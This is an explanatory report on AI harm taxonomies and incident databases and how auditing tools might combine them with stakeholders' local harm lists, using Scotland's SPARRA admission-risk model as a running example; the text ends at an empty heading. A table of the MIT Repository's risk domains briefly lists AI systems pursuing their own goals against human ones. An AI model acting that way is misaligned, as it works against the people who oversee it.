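# AI harm taxonomies and how auditing tools can combine them with local lists of harms

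## What harm taxonomies are for and where they enter an audit

A harm taxonomy is a published, organised set of categories for the ways artificial intelligence (AI) systems can hurt people. It is meant for many systems, so the same categories, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, can apply to both a hiring tool and a chatbot. Rismani, Henne and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, give the usual reason for making one, which is that developers who know the range of possible harms can better anticipate what their own system might do and can build in controls. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, put the number of existing taxonomies at 74 or more.

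A local harm list covers a single system and is drawn up by that system's stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses it, is affected by it, runs it or regulates it. In late 2024, members of the public in Scotland drew up such a list while helping to design an audit of a health model, and they asked for an existing taxonomy as well. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, who ran the sessions, agreed in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (2025) that both are needed but left open how an auditing tool should use them.

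The model was SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which predicts a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Public Health Scotland, the national public health body, calculates scores every month for about 80% of the population. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) explains that scores run from 1 to 99, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated probability. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) use the scores to plan preventive care. They once had an incentive to review patients who scored between 40 and 60, to find people whose high risk had gone unnoticed. The third version of the model has been in use since 2012. In the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the developers of a fourth version list its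 inputs as demographic data, including an index of local deprivation, and routine health records such as prescriptions and earlier admissions.

### Harm, risk, mechanism and cause

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) points out that most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. Writers who do define it usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest, and an interest as anything in which a person has a stake. Under this definition, an activity harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

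Some known weaknesses of Feinberg's definition matter to anyone compiling a list of harms. People have stakes in surprising things, so an outsider may not recognise a setback that is real to the person who suffers it. People also get used to bad conditions, and may report no setback where most reasonable observers would see one. Feinberg also distinguished harms from wrongs, by which he meant unjust treatment. Diberardino and colleagues imagine an automated system that selects an employee for a layoff on justifiable grounds. The employee is harmed, though nobody has wronged them. A list of injustices alone would miss such cases.

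In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O’Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025) find the word "harm" too subjective and instead write of "events", which can be good or bad. They are part of the same research project as the SPARRA sessions.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, makes a related distinction between AI incidents and AI hazards. In *Name it to tame it*, an incident is an event that has led to actual harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Many "risk taxonomies", however, are lists of harms without likelihoods. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, for example, use "risk" to mean the abstract harm itself.

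Galdon Clavell and colleagues' more useful distinction is between a harm, its mechanisms and its causes. With discriminatory outcomes, the harm is that members of one group systematically end up worse off. A mechanism is the way the system's behaviour produces that harm, such as giving the group worse service. A cause lies further back, such as training data that do not represent the group. Many catalogues mix the three, and they give the example of lists that place "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". An auditor needs to keep them apart in order to measure the harm, probe for the mechanism and recommend a remedy for the cause. The border is not always sharp, since Galdon Clavell and colleagues count unrepresentative training data as a cause but "dataset bias" as a mechanism.

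In SPARRA's case, a patient who rarely sees a doctor could have few medical records (the cause). The score could then understate the patient's risk (the mechanism), and the patient could miss preventive care that would have kept them out of hospital (the harm).

Evidence about a system's errors does not by itself establish a harm. Thoma and colleagues compared SPARRA's errors across groups, using the records of about 4.3 million people. The score was reasonably well calibrated in almost every group, meaning that of people who scored 20, roughly 20 in 100 had an emergency admission or died within the year. But the share of low-scoring people who had such an event differed a good deal between groups, and was higher among over-65s than under-25s and in towns than in the countryside.

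Both findings can hold at once. Suppose GPs review everyone who scores 40 or more, and the people below that line all score 5 in one group and 30 in another. About 5 in 100 of the unreviewed people in the first group will have an emergency, compared with about 30 in 100 in the second, even though every score is accurate. Thoma and colleagues conclude that the differences do not show a problem with the score. However, they had no data on what GPs did with it, so they could not say whether any group had lost out on care. They could also compare only the groups identifiable in Public Health Scotland's data. An auditor has to look beyond the model's statistics to learn which setbacks matter, and to whom.

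### The stages of an audit

An audit is a systematic, documented check of a system against stated criteria. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues take their definition from the 2018 edition of an international guideline for auditing management systems, which also requires the process to be independent and the evaluation objective. The current edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), covers initiating, preparing, conducting and reporting an audit, and following up on it. Auditors of management systems can often take their criteria from a standard, a company policy or a law, but auditors of AI frequently have to work out what could go wrong first.

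The SPARRA researchers adopt four audit stages from *AI auditing*, a review by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024). In harms discovery, auditors establish that an AI system is in use and what damage it might do. In standards identification, they settle the criteria. In performance analysis, they measure the system against those criteria, and in communication and advocacy, they publish the result and press for change. The last stage often fails. Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of AI audits lead to the accountability their authors hoped for.

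In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of audit tools. They collected 390 of them, including software, checklists, databases and guidebooks, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They divide the audit process more finely, into seven stages.

| Stage | What the tools help auditors to do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
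| Harms discovery | Choose systems to audit and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Formulate the principles and norms for the audit | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a model or its data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather their own evidence of how the system behaves | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain that behaviour | 116 |
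| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise action in response to harms | 13 |

The figures sum to more than 390, so some tools evidently count at more than one stage. They are also slightly inconsistent, since a summary table in the same paper gives 45 tools for harms discovery. By either count, about one tool in nine helps find harms, while nearly half help with standards. The harms-discovery group consists of educational material, channels for reporting incidents, and directories of systems that somebody might audit. Incident databases mostly record harms that have already happened. Ojewale and colleagues found few tools for identifying and working with the people a system affects. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, is one.

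The survey's searches were in English, turned up mainly Western tools and ended in September 2023, so its counts are better evidence of an imbalance than of what exists today. Since dozens of taxonomies are available, the imbalance suggests that auditors lack help turning a general catalogue, or a group's experience of a system, into a list of the harms worth testing for in that system.

Auditors first use a list of harms at harms discovery, and they need it again at every later stage. They have to turn each harm into a criterion, find a measurement for each criterion, and report the results under some set of names. *Queering the Audits* (2026), an audit of AI harms to queer communities, used one ready-made classification, the 4Cs, at two of these stages. Four groups of participants each received a scenario and spent 30 minutes sorting harms with the 4Cs. The researchers then coded every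 harm with the same classification and compared the four cases to look for patterns. The 30-minute limit constrained the depth of the analysis, as the researchers acknowledge, but the comparison would have been much harder without common categories.

### What each kind of list offers

The simpler advantage of a taxonomy is its breadth. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe using their top-level categories to help set an audit's scope. An audit of a CV-screening tool should cover bias, privacy, governance and transparency, and an audit of a self-driving car should also cover reliability, security and the risks of autonomous agents. Stakeholders who start from their own experience may never mention some of these categories. Professional auditors also want help covering this range. One civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that they wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components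 of an audit".

Comparability is harder to achieve. A regulator can compare two auditors' findings if both use the same categories, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that regulators cannot readily do this now. They have a stake in the argument because they work for Eticas, an auditing firm that publishes its categories but keeps most of its test methods private. Their point still seems right, but it is also a criticism of the current taxonomies. There are 74 in circulation, so results are comparable only where auditors chose the same one or where somebody has made a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries in one list to those in another. Few auditors appear to use a common scheme. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which 7% used a standardised framework for their overall procedure.

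The main reasons to use a local list are relevance and legitimacy. There is some evidence for its relevance. O'Hara and colleagues cite case studies in which end-users identified harms that formal testing had missed. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also credits users' knowledge of their own situation with uncovering harms that technical evaluations may overlook. General taxonomies can miss locally relevant harms because of the audience they were made for. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues that existing taxonomies typically cater to practitioners and governments and often overlook the wider public.

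An audit's legitimacy depends on who decides which harms count. People who have to live with a system have a claim to help set the criteria for judging it, and auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that participation could give those people more confidence in the result. The auditors also worried about "participation washing", where an organisation consults people for show. Xiao and colleagues note that some scholars similarly suspect that participatory methods serve companies' risk management more than accountability. A local list of harms is therefore legitimate only if the audit acts on it.

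Feinberg's definition of harm suggests that an audit needs both a general catalogue and a local list. If a harm is a setback to something in which a person has a stake, that person often knows the stake best, and a general catalogue will get some stakes wrong. But a person who has adapted to poor treatment may not report it, and a catalogue drawn from many other cases can prompt an auditor to ask about it. The practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed asked for standardised frameworks, but also for standards that were more specific to the context and broader in scope. Ojewale and colleagues add that standards have to be compatible with practice, and they found few tools that were broad, context-specific and practical.

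Some auditors already mix standard and local material in other parts of their work. In the *Impact Matters!* (2026) method, auditors start with a standard interview guide, then tailor it to the project and add their own questions after reading the project's documentation and talking to independent experts in the field. This is workable for interviews, where adding a question takes little effort, but adding a harm takes more work because somebody has to define it, find data for it and decide what result would be acceptable.

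### The question the SPARRA researchers left open

The SPARRA sessions were part of PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a project of seven British universities that began in May 2024. PHAWM studies participatory audits, in which stakeholders without AI expertise set the criteria or judge the system themselves. Across three workshops, participants identified a range of potential harms and said that a pre-existing taxonomy would help. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues wrote that both the participants' own lists and a taxonomy are needed, and that "which taxonomies are applicable" and how auditing tools should use them required more discussion.

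The first half of that question concerns whether a taxonomy suits the system being audited. SPARRA produces a number for a doctor to read, and a taxonomy designed for chatbots may be of little help with harms such as missed preventive care. The second half concerns how the tool uses the taxonomy. It could show participants the taxonomy before they start, or use it afterwards to check for gaps. Its designers also have to decide what to do with a local harm that matches no category, and which wording to keep when a local entry and a standard one overlap.

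PHAWM has since released a free auditing tool. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes how the tool and its accompanying framework help participants identify positive and negative impacts, create metrics for them, and pass or fail the system against their own criteria. The announcement does not mention a taxonomy.

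## Taxonomies built from research literature and expert judgement

Many harm taxonomies are based on research literature and expert discussion rather than records of past harm. They can include harms that nobody has suffered yet, which is useful with a new technology, but they depend on what experts and scholars have thought to write about. An auditor choosing among these taxonomies needs to know the method behind each one, because it affects which harms are missing.

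### Risks that experts foresaw in language models

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in 2021 and *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* in 2022. A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, and chatbots run on such models. By November 2025 the 2021 paper had 1,106 citations, the most of any AI risk framework that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *The AI Risk Repository*.

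Weidinger and colleagues drew on their own expertise and on literature from computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. They included risks that nobody had yet observed in a language model but that experience with other language technologies gave reason to expect. The 2022 version has six areas:

- Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion, such as text that treats a woman doctor as an exception to the word "doctor".
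- Information hazards, such as a model that repeats personal details from its training text.
- Misinformation harms, such as wrong information about the law.
- Malicious uses, such as a scammer imitating someone the victim trusts.
- Human-computer interaction harms, such as users confiding in a system because it seems human.
- Environmental and socioeconomic harms, such as the carbon emissions from training a model.

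Researchers using this method start from a technology and consider what it might do, so the list is strongest on harms that text can cause. Slattery and colleagues compared both papers with their own list of 24 kinds of risk and found 13 in each. Neither paper covered security attacks on AI systems, loss of human agency, competition between developers or weak governance. Both also omitted the whole group of entries about AI safety and failure, which includes systems that are not good enough at their task. The count of 13 may overstate the papers' coverage, because Slattery and colleagues built their list by extending Weidinger's.

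*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) distinguishes three layers at which evaluators can look for harm. The capability layer covers what a system does when tested by itself. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

The layers are also useful for auditing systems other than language models. For SPARRA, the Scottish hospital-admission model, an auditor would examine how accurate the scores are, then how GPs use them, then who receives preventive care across Scotland. Thoma and colleagues' comparison of SPARRA's errors belongs to the first layer, capability, and they had no data on how GPs use the scores. The same harm can appear at all three layers, so the layers help an auditor decide where to look but do not add to the list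 of harms.

### A scoping review of computing research

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) wrote *Sociotechnical Harms* to give practitioners a taxonomy they could apply to any algorithmic system. The team, most of whom worked at Google, carried out a scoping review (a structured survey of the literature on a topic).

They first searched a large index of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which gave them 85 articles. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the output of relevant organisations, then removed 38 that were off topic or unavailable in full, leaving 172. Two researchers independently read every source and recorded how it described harm, adding a new code whenever they found a new kind.

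The team then used thematic analysis to group those codes. They merged near-synonyms, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and when several terms could name the same cluster, they chose the one used most often in the literature. They repeated the grouping three times. They kept the number of main categories small to suit users who knew little about harms. Finally, they asked product managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers, ethicists and social scientists to try the result on real or imagined projects.

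| Type of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs that stereotype, demean or erase a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" mostly returns Black women |
| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money | A recruitment system ranks men's CVs above other people's |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
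| Interpersonal | Damage to relationships, safety, health, privacy or a person's sense of control | A man uses a car's app to interfere with his former partner's air conditioning |
| Social system | Damage to public information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts give the illusion that many people agree |

The types overlap. If SPARRA's scores were too low for a group with sparse medical records, the error would be a quality-of-service harm. If patients in that group then missed preventive care, they would also suffer an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues expect such overlaps and accept that one system can cause several harms at once. That seems reasonable for a tool meant to prompt ideas, but it makes harms difficult to count, since one auditor could record a problem as one harm and another could record it as two.

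A scoping review can only collect harms already named in print. The definitions of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm reflect strong agreement in the literature, while the other two types emerged during the grouping. Representational and allocative harm may also look more established than they are, because the team used both names as search terms. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mainly in English and reflect Western views, and they suspect that researchers have written too little about cultural and quality-of-service harms. They warn against treating the taxonomy as comprehensive or using it to add up the total harm a system does.

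Only people who build or study AI systems tried out the taxonomy during the consultation. They could judge whether the terms made sense to a product team, but a patient or a benefits claimant might categorize the same experiences quite differently.

### How the MIT AI Risk Repository was assembled

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, collected entries from existing taxonomies in a database and created two new taxonomies to sort them. They did this because different frameworks used the same terms to mean different things. "Privacy", for example, refers in one framework to a model leaking its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. The database in the March 2026 journal version has 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks.

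On 4 April 2024, the team ran its main search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, looking for documents about AI that mentioned a framework, taxonomy or review together with risk, harm or hazard. Later citation searches and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. To avoid reading them all, the team used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and ranks the records most likely to be relevant first. Two reviewers labelled a random sample to train it, then worked down the ranking until 50 records in a row had been irrelevant and other stopping conditions were met. They screened 7,945 records, leaving 9,343 unread.

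This procedure nearly missed one of four key papers that the team knew the search should find. By the time the reviewers reached the stopping point, only three had come up, and the program had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down. When the team switched to a different ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. Other relevant frameworks could still be among the unread records.

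Slattery and colleagues read 91 documents in full and accepted 43 for the MIT AI Risk Repository. They have since added 31 more from 122 that experts and members of the public recommended. The *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions between August 2024 and December 2025. Some of the latest additions are based on recorded incidents (499 in one case), so the Repository includes more than what experts foresaw.

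Slattery and colleagues excluded AI risk frameworks that were limited to one industry, place or category of risk, or that were not in English. This matters to auditors because a taxonomy of harms from AI in health care, for example, would have been left out. The researchers suggest that people working in a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with a specialised taxonomy.

Five authors then copied the categories and subcategories of each framework into a spreadsheet, keeping the original descriptions and page numbers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* offers the database for anyone to copy, and an auditor can use the page numbers to trace an entry to its source passage. Some of the 1,725 entries describe the same risk. If ten frameworks list privacy, the database has at least ten entries on it. A framework with many fine subcategories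 also contributes more entries than one with a few broad headings.

### Best-fit framework synthesis, step by step

The team could have built their categories from nothing, but that would have been slow with so many entries. They used best-fit framework synthesis instead, a method that adapts an existing classification:

1. Choose the published framework that best suits the purpose.
2. Sort a sample of entries into its categories.
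3. Look for common themes among the entries that do not fit.
4. Reword, add or rearrange categories to make room for them.
5. Sort again, and repeat until the categories accommodate all the relevant entries.

This approach is faster, but the first framework affects how the team sees everything afterwards. Slattery and colleagues recognise the problem and tried to limit it by classifying entries according to their exact wording, without guessing at the intended meaning.

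They went through the process twice because they had collected two kinds of framework. Some described how a risk comes about and others described the resulting damage, and the entries in each kind did not fit the categories of the other.

The team based the causal taxonomy on a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how AI might become dangerous. Yampolskiy combined two timings (before and after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, and independently by the AI itself) to get eight pathways. The team split "cause" in two, recording separately whether a risk came from inside the AI system and whether anybody intended it. Three team members tested this and found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing are causes too. The team replaced it with the actor responsible, called "entity" in the final version. They also moved "environment"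 out of the intent category, because coders had used it only to mean that there was no actor. The categories were stable after three rounds.

The final causal taxonomy asks three things about each risk:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes it.
- **Intent:** whether it is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether it occurs before or after deployment.

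Entity, intent and timing each also have an "other" option for entries that are mixed or unclear. If SPARRA gave too low a score to a patient with few medical records, the entry would be classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. If a GP ignored an accurate score, the entity would be human. If a GP reasonably trusted a misleading score, the doctor and the model would cause the harm together, so the entity would have to be "other". That option also covers every entry whose original author was vague, and about a fifth of the entries ended up there. Slattery and colleagues say that many risks arise from interactions between humans and AI, so the taxonomy is weakest for systems that advise a human decision-maker.

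Of the entries that could be classified, 42% listed an AI system as the cause and 38% listed humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. More entries concerned the period after deployment (62%) than before it (13%). These figures describe how authors have written about risk, so an auditor cannot use them to estimate how often each cause leads to harm in practice.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of damage or danger. The team started from Weidinger's six areas, which were widely cited and unusually comprehensive. Many entries did not fit these areas, especially those on failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses, competition between developers and poor governance. The team therefore added a seventh domain and several subdomains, but the other six domains still resemble Weidinger's. The table shows the share of frameworks with at least one entry in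 each domain and subdomain.

| Domain | Share of frameworks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Compromise of privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) |
| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (16%) |
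| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and poorer employment (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
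| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

The team placed 1,506 entries (87%) in this taxonomy. The rest were too vague or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. That definition was loose enough to include some causes of harm, such as competition between developers, as well as harms themselves.

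### What the Repository's coverage figures mean

The frameworks addressed an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest addressed one, and the broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), addressed 20. Shelby and colleagues' 2023 conference version addressed 10.

The same frameworks score much higher when measured by the seven domains, averaging 67%, because a framework gets credit for a whole domain if it mentions any part of it. For example, most frameworks have an entry on unfair discrimination, but only 16% have one on unequal performance across groups, which Thoma and colleagues examined in SPARRA. An auditor who picked one of these taxonomies at random and followed its headings could easily miss that test.

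The exact numbers may be unreliable. Coders assigned each entry to the single most relevant subdomain, even when it belonged in several. AI-generated disinformation, for example, is both misinformation and misuse. The coding therefore understates what frameworks with broad entries cover. The 2022 preprint by Shelby and colleagues lists job displacement and information "bubbles", yet the coders recorded the conference version as covering neither poorer employment nor the loss of consensus reality. The two versions may differ, but the one-subdomain rule probably explains part of this mismatch. Only one reviewer coded each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

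A more basic limitation works in the opposite direction, because the 24 subdomains come from the same literature that the figures describe, so a harm that all 74 frameworks overlooked cannot lower any framework's score. The figures are good evidence that most taxonomies are partial compared with the literature as a whole, but much weaker evidence of how many of the harms relevant to a particular system a list can accommodate, as a share of the total, which is the coverage an auditor needs to know.

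There is some evidence that researchers emphasise different risks from developers. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 model cards, the notes that developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face, and compared them with the Repository. Developers concentrated on technical issues such as bias and safety, whereas researchers gave more attention to broader social ones. An auditor relying on the Repository would therefore be wise to read the developer's documentation as well.

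Slattery and colleagues recommend using the seven domains to structure audits and the 24 subdomains as a checklist. They suggest that organisations could show diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. This would guard against forgetting an entire area, but auditors cannot use the Repository to decide where to spend most effort, because it does not record how likely or severe any risk is. The frequency of a risk in the Repository reflects only how many authors chose to include it.

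### A list of harms tested against ethical theories

Reviews of the literature leave open why an entry belongs on the list. In January 2026, Khan and Prithula tried to answer this with moral philosophy in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*. Their taxonomy, HARM66+, has 66 types of harm in eleven categories. Five categories cover harms beyond the individual, to the environment, digital technology, physical infrastructure, the economy, and society and politics. The other six cover harms to a person's body, mind, reputation or identity, relationships, legal and political standing, and finances or work. Loss of medical privacy, for example, comes under reputation and identity.

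Khan and Prithula say their taxonomy is grounded in eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on well-being, and deontology, which judges them by duties. However, they don't show how they derived any harm from a theory. They drew up the categories with reference to existing lists, then rated whether each theory would condemn each category directly, indirectly, conditionally or not at all. For example, they rated psychological harm as directly wrong under utilitarianism, because it reduces well-being, but only indirectly wrong under natural law theory, which they take to be mainly concerned with the body.

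By their measure, nine categories have strong support across the theories and two have moderate support. Their averages fit a scale on which direct condemnation scores 3, indirect 2 and conditional 1. They report that all eleven results are statistically significant, and their statistics match a test of whether the average differs from zero. This adds very little, because they rated no category as neutral under any theory, so every average was bound to be above zero. A harder test would have included setbacks that many people would not count as ethical harms, such as a firm losing customers to a better product, to check whether the theories excluded them.

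Khan and Prithula also asked whether removing any category would leave some harm impossible to express, and concluded that all eleven were needed. They mapped the list onto more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents and tested it against the fictional harms in 16 works of science fiction. They designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but fraud appears under both the economy and personal finances, and political oppression appears under both society and the individual. One entry, "AI and Automation Harm", identifies a source of harm but not what anyone loses.

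The ethical approach covers some things that a literature review tends to miss. Khan and Prithula list who or what can suffer a harm, including dead people, ecosystems and public trust, none of which can take part in a workshop. They also consider how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. In SPARRA's case, this would separate a preventable death from an unnecessary appointment, although both could follow from a wrong score. The ethical theories also weigh harms differently. A utilitarian gives great weight to small harms that affect many people, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls gives priority to the worst-off. This disagreement is useful because an auditor has to take some position on it when deciding which results are acceptable, and naming the theory makes the choice easier to challenge.

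Moral theory can explain why missing preventive care is a harm, but it does not provide knowledge of the system. No theory would lead an auditor to ask how the GPs' former incentive to review mid-range scores affected patients just below that range.

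## Taxonomies built from incidents and public complaints

Researchers also build taxonomies from cases in which AI systems have already harmed people. They gather news stories, court filings or complaints, describe the harm in each one and group similar harms together. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives two examples, a taxonomy of privacy risks drawn from 321 incidents and one of system failures drawn from 283. An auditor can check such categories against real events, but a harm that nobody reported is unlikely to get a category.

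Researchers who work from incidents usually start with existing taxonomies. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children. They took their main categories from earlier taxonomies, including those of Shelby and Weidinger, and tested them on a first batch of cases. Some cases did not fit any type of harm devised with adults in mind, so they added types such as sexualisation and compulsive use. The incidents mainly changed the finer detail within the main categories.

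### What gets into the record

Three public collections supply most of the incidents. Volunteers edit the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from experts and the public. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) draws on news, research and legal documents. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find incidents in the international news, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts its total at over 17,000. The monitor's size gives it a lot of weight when researchers pool the three collections. Of the 1,331 cases that Jiao and colleagues studied, 1,143 came from the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

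Collections define an incident differently. AIAAIC's definition requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public". The AI Incident Database's definition is looser. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. They add that the database records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. Auditors should therefore be careful when comparing counts from different collections.

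Press attention affects all three. Companies have little incentive to publicise their own failures, so a case is often recorded only because a journalist, lawyer or researcher took an interest. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counts more than 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database since its launch in November 2020, including 279 added since the start of 2025. Some of that growth may come from wider use of AI and some from people sending in more reports, but the counts don't show how much comes from each.

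Slow or diffuse harms are the hardest to record as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the difficulty of recording both cases that last so long that the systems involved change and harms to society as a whole that nobody can attribute to a technical failure.

SPARRA could cause a serious harm that none of these collections would record. Suppose the model scored a patient too low and the GP never called the patient in. The patient might not know that the score existed, and an emergency admission months later would look like bad luck, so a newspaper would have no event to report.

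### The AIAAIC taxonomy

By 2023, AIAAIC was finding its Repository difficult to manage, partly because its old classification did not suit generative AI and other new technologies. That June it put out an open call for help, and more than 25 volunteers joined a working group, including journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* describes how they built a new taxonomy. They had about 1,500 incidents and issues to draw on, and they also surveyed about 50 people, mostly users of the Repository, reviewed earlier taxonomies and consulted human rights charters. They then showed a first version to experts at charities, universities and news publishers, who commented on topics such as economics, law and sustainability.

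The result has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

| Type of harm | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft; loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury; property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction; trauma |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation; loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings; monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination; loss of benefits |
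| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses; worse public services |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference; concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions; excessive water use |

AIAAIC collects "issues" as well as incidents, which probably lets it cover gradual harms such as carbon emissions. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in September 2024, and noted AIAAIC's emphasis on broad impacts such as job displacement and environmental damage. The working group compared its taxonomy with eight others and found an environmental category in only three of them.

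Annotators can record as many harms as they find in an incident. They mark each one "actual" if the sources state that it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. If a SPARRA patient missed preventive care, annotators could record deteriorating health under physical harm, lost access to public services under human rights, and worse public services under societal harm. All three would be correct, and a patient could probably understand them without help.

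The volunteers tested the taxonomy in nine rounds between February and April 2024, making more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents with a tool they had built for the purpose. For each incident, the tool drew a diagram of the annotators' choices and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. The group reviewed the cases on which annotators disagreed and adjusted the taxonomy week by week.

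However, the group published no alpha values and did not name the categories that people confused. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy before it was published. The annotators had helped to write the definitions, so even a high score would be weak evidence of how consistently a patient or a newly hired auditor would apply them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) analysed annotations from the spring of 2024 and found that human rights and civil liberties was the most frequent type, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators agreed.

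Some definitions overlap, so annotators are likely to confuse the categories. They could label a worker's replacement by a machine as "livelihood loss" under financial harm or "job loss" under societal harm. Addiction has its own entry but also appears in the definition of over-reliance as a possible result. Annotators can select both categories, so they don't have to choose between them, but this makes the totals harder to compare.

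### MIT's AI Incident Tracker

Careful manual annotation takes a lot of work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes how two CSET annotators independently classified each incident before a peer review. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to assess the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database and rate the harm in 13 categories. Ten come from CSET's harm framework. The team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

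The tracker's severity ratings help an auditor decide what to test first, and MIT's main Repository has none. But the lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a low rating could mean that the harm was trivial or that no reporter asked about it. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as workers being displaced. An error that made 10,000 patients each miss one appointment might be negligible in every case and still matter a great deal.

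The team reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figures, which are due in a later article. Without them, the comparison is not very reassuring, because if the two experts often disagreed, the model could match their rate of agreement and still be wrong much of the time.

### How far annotators agree

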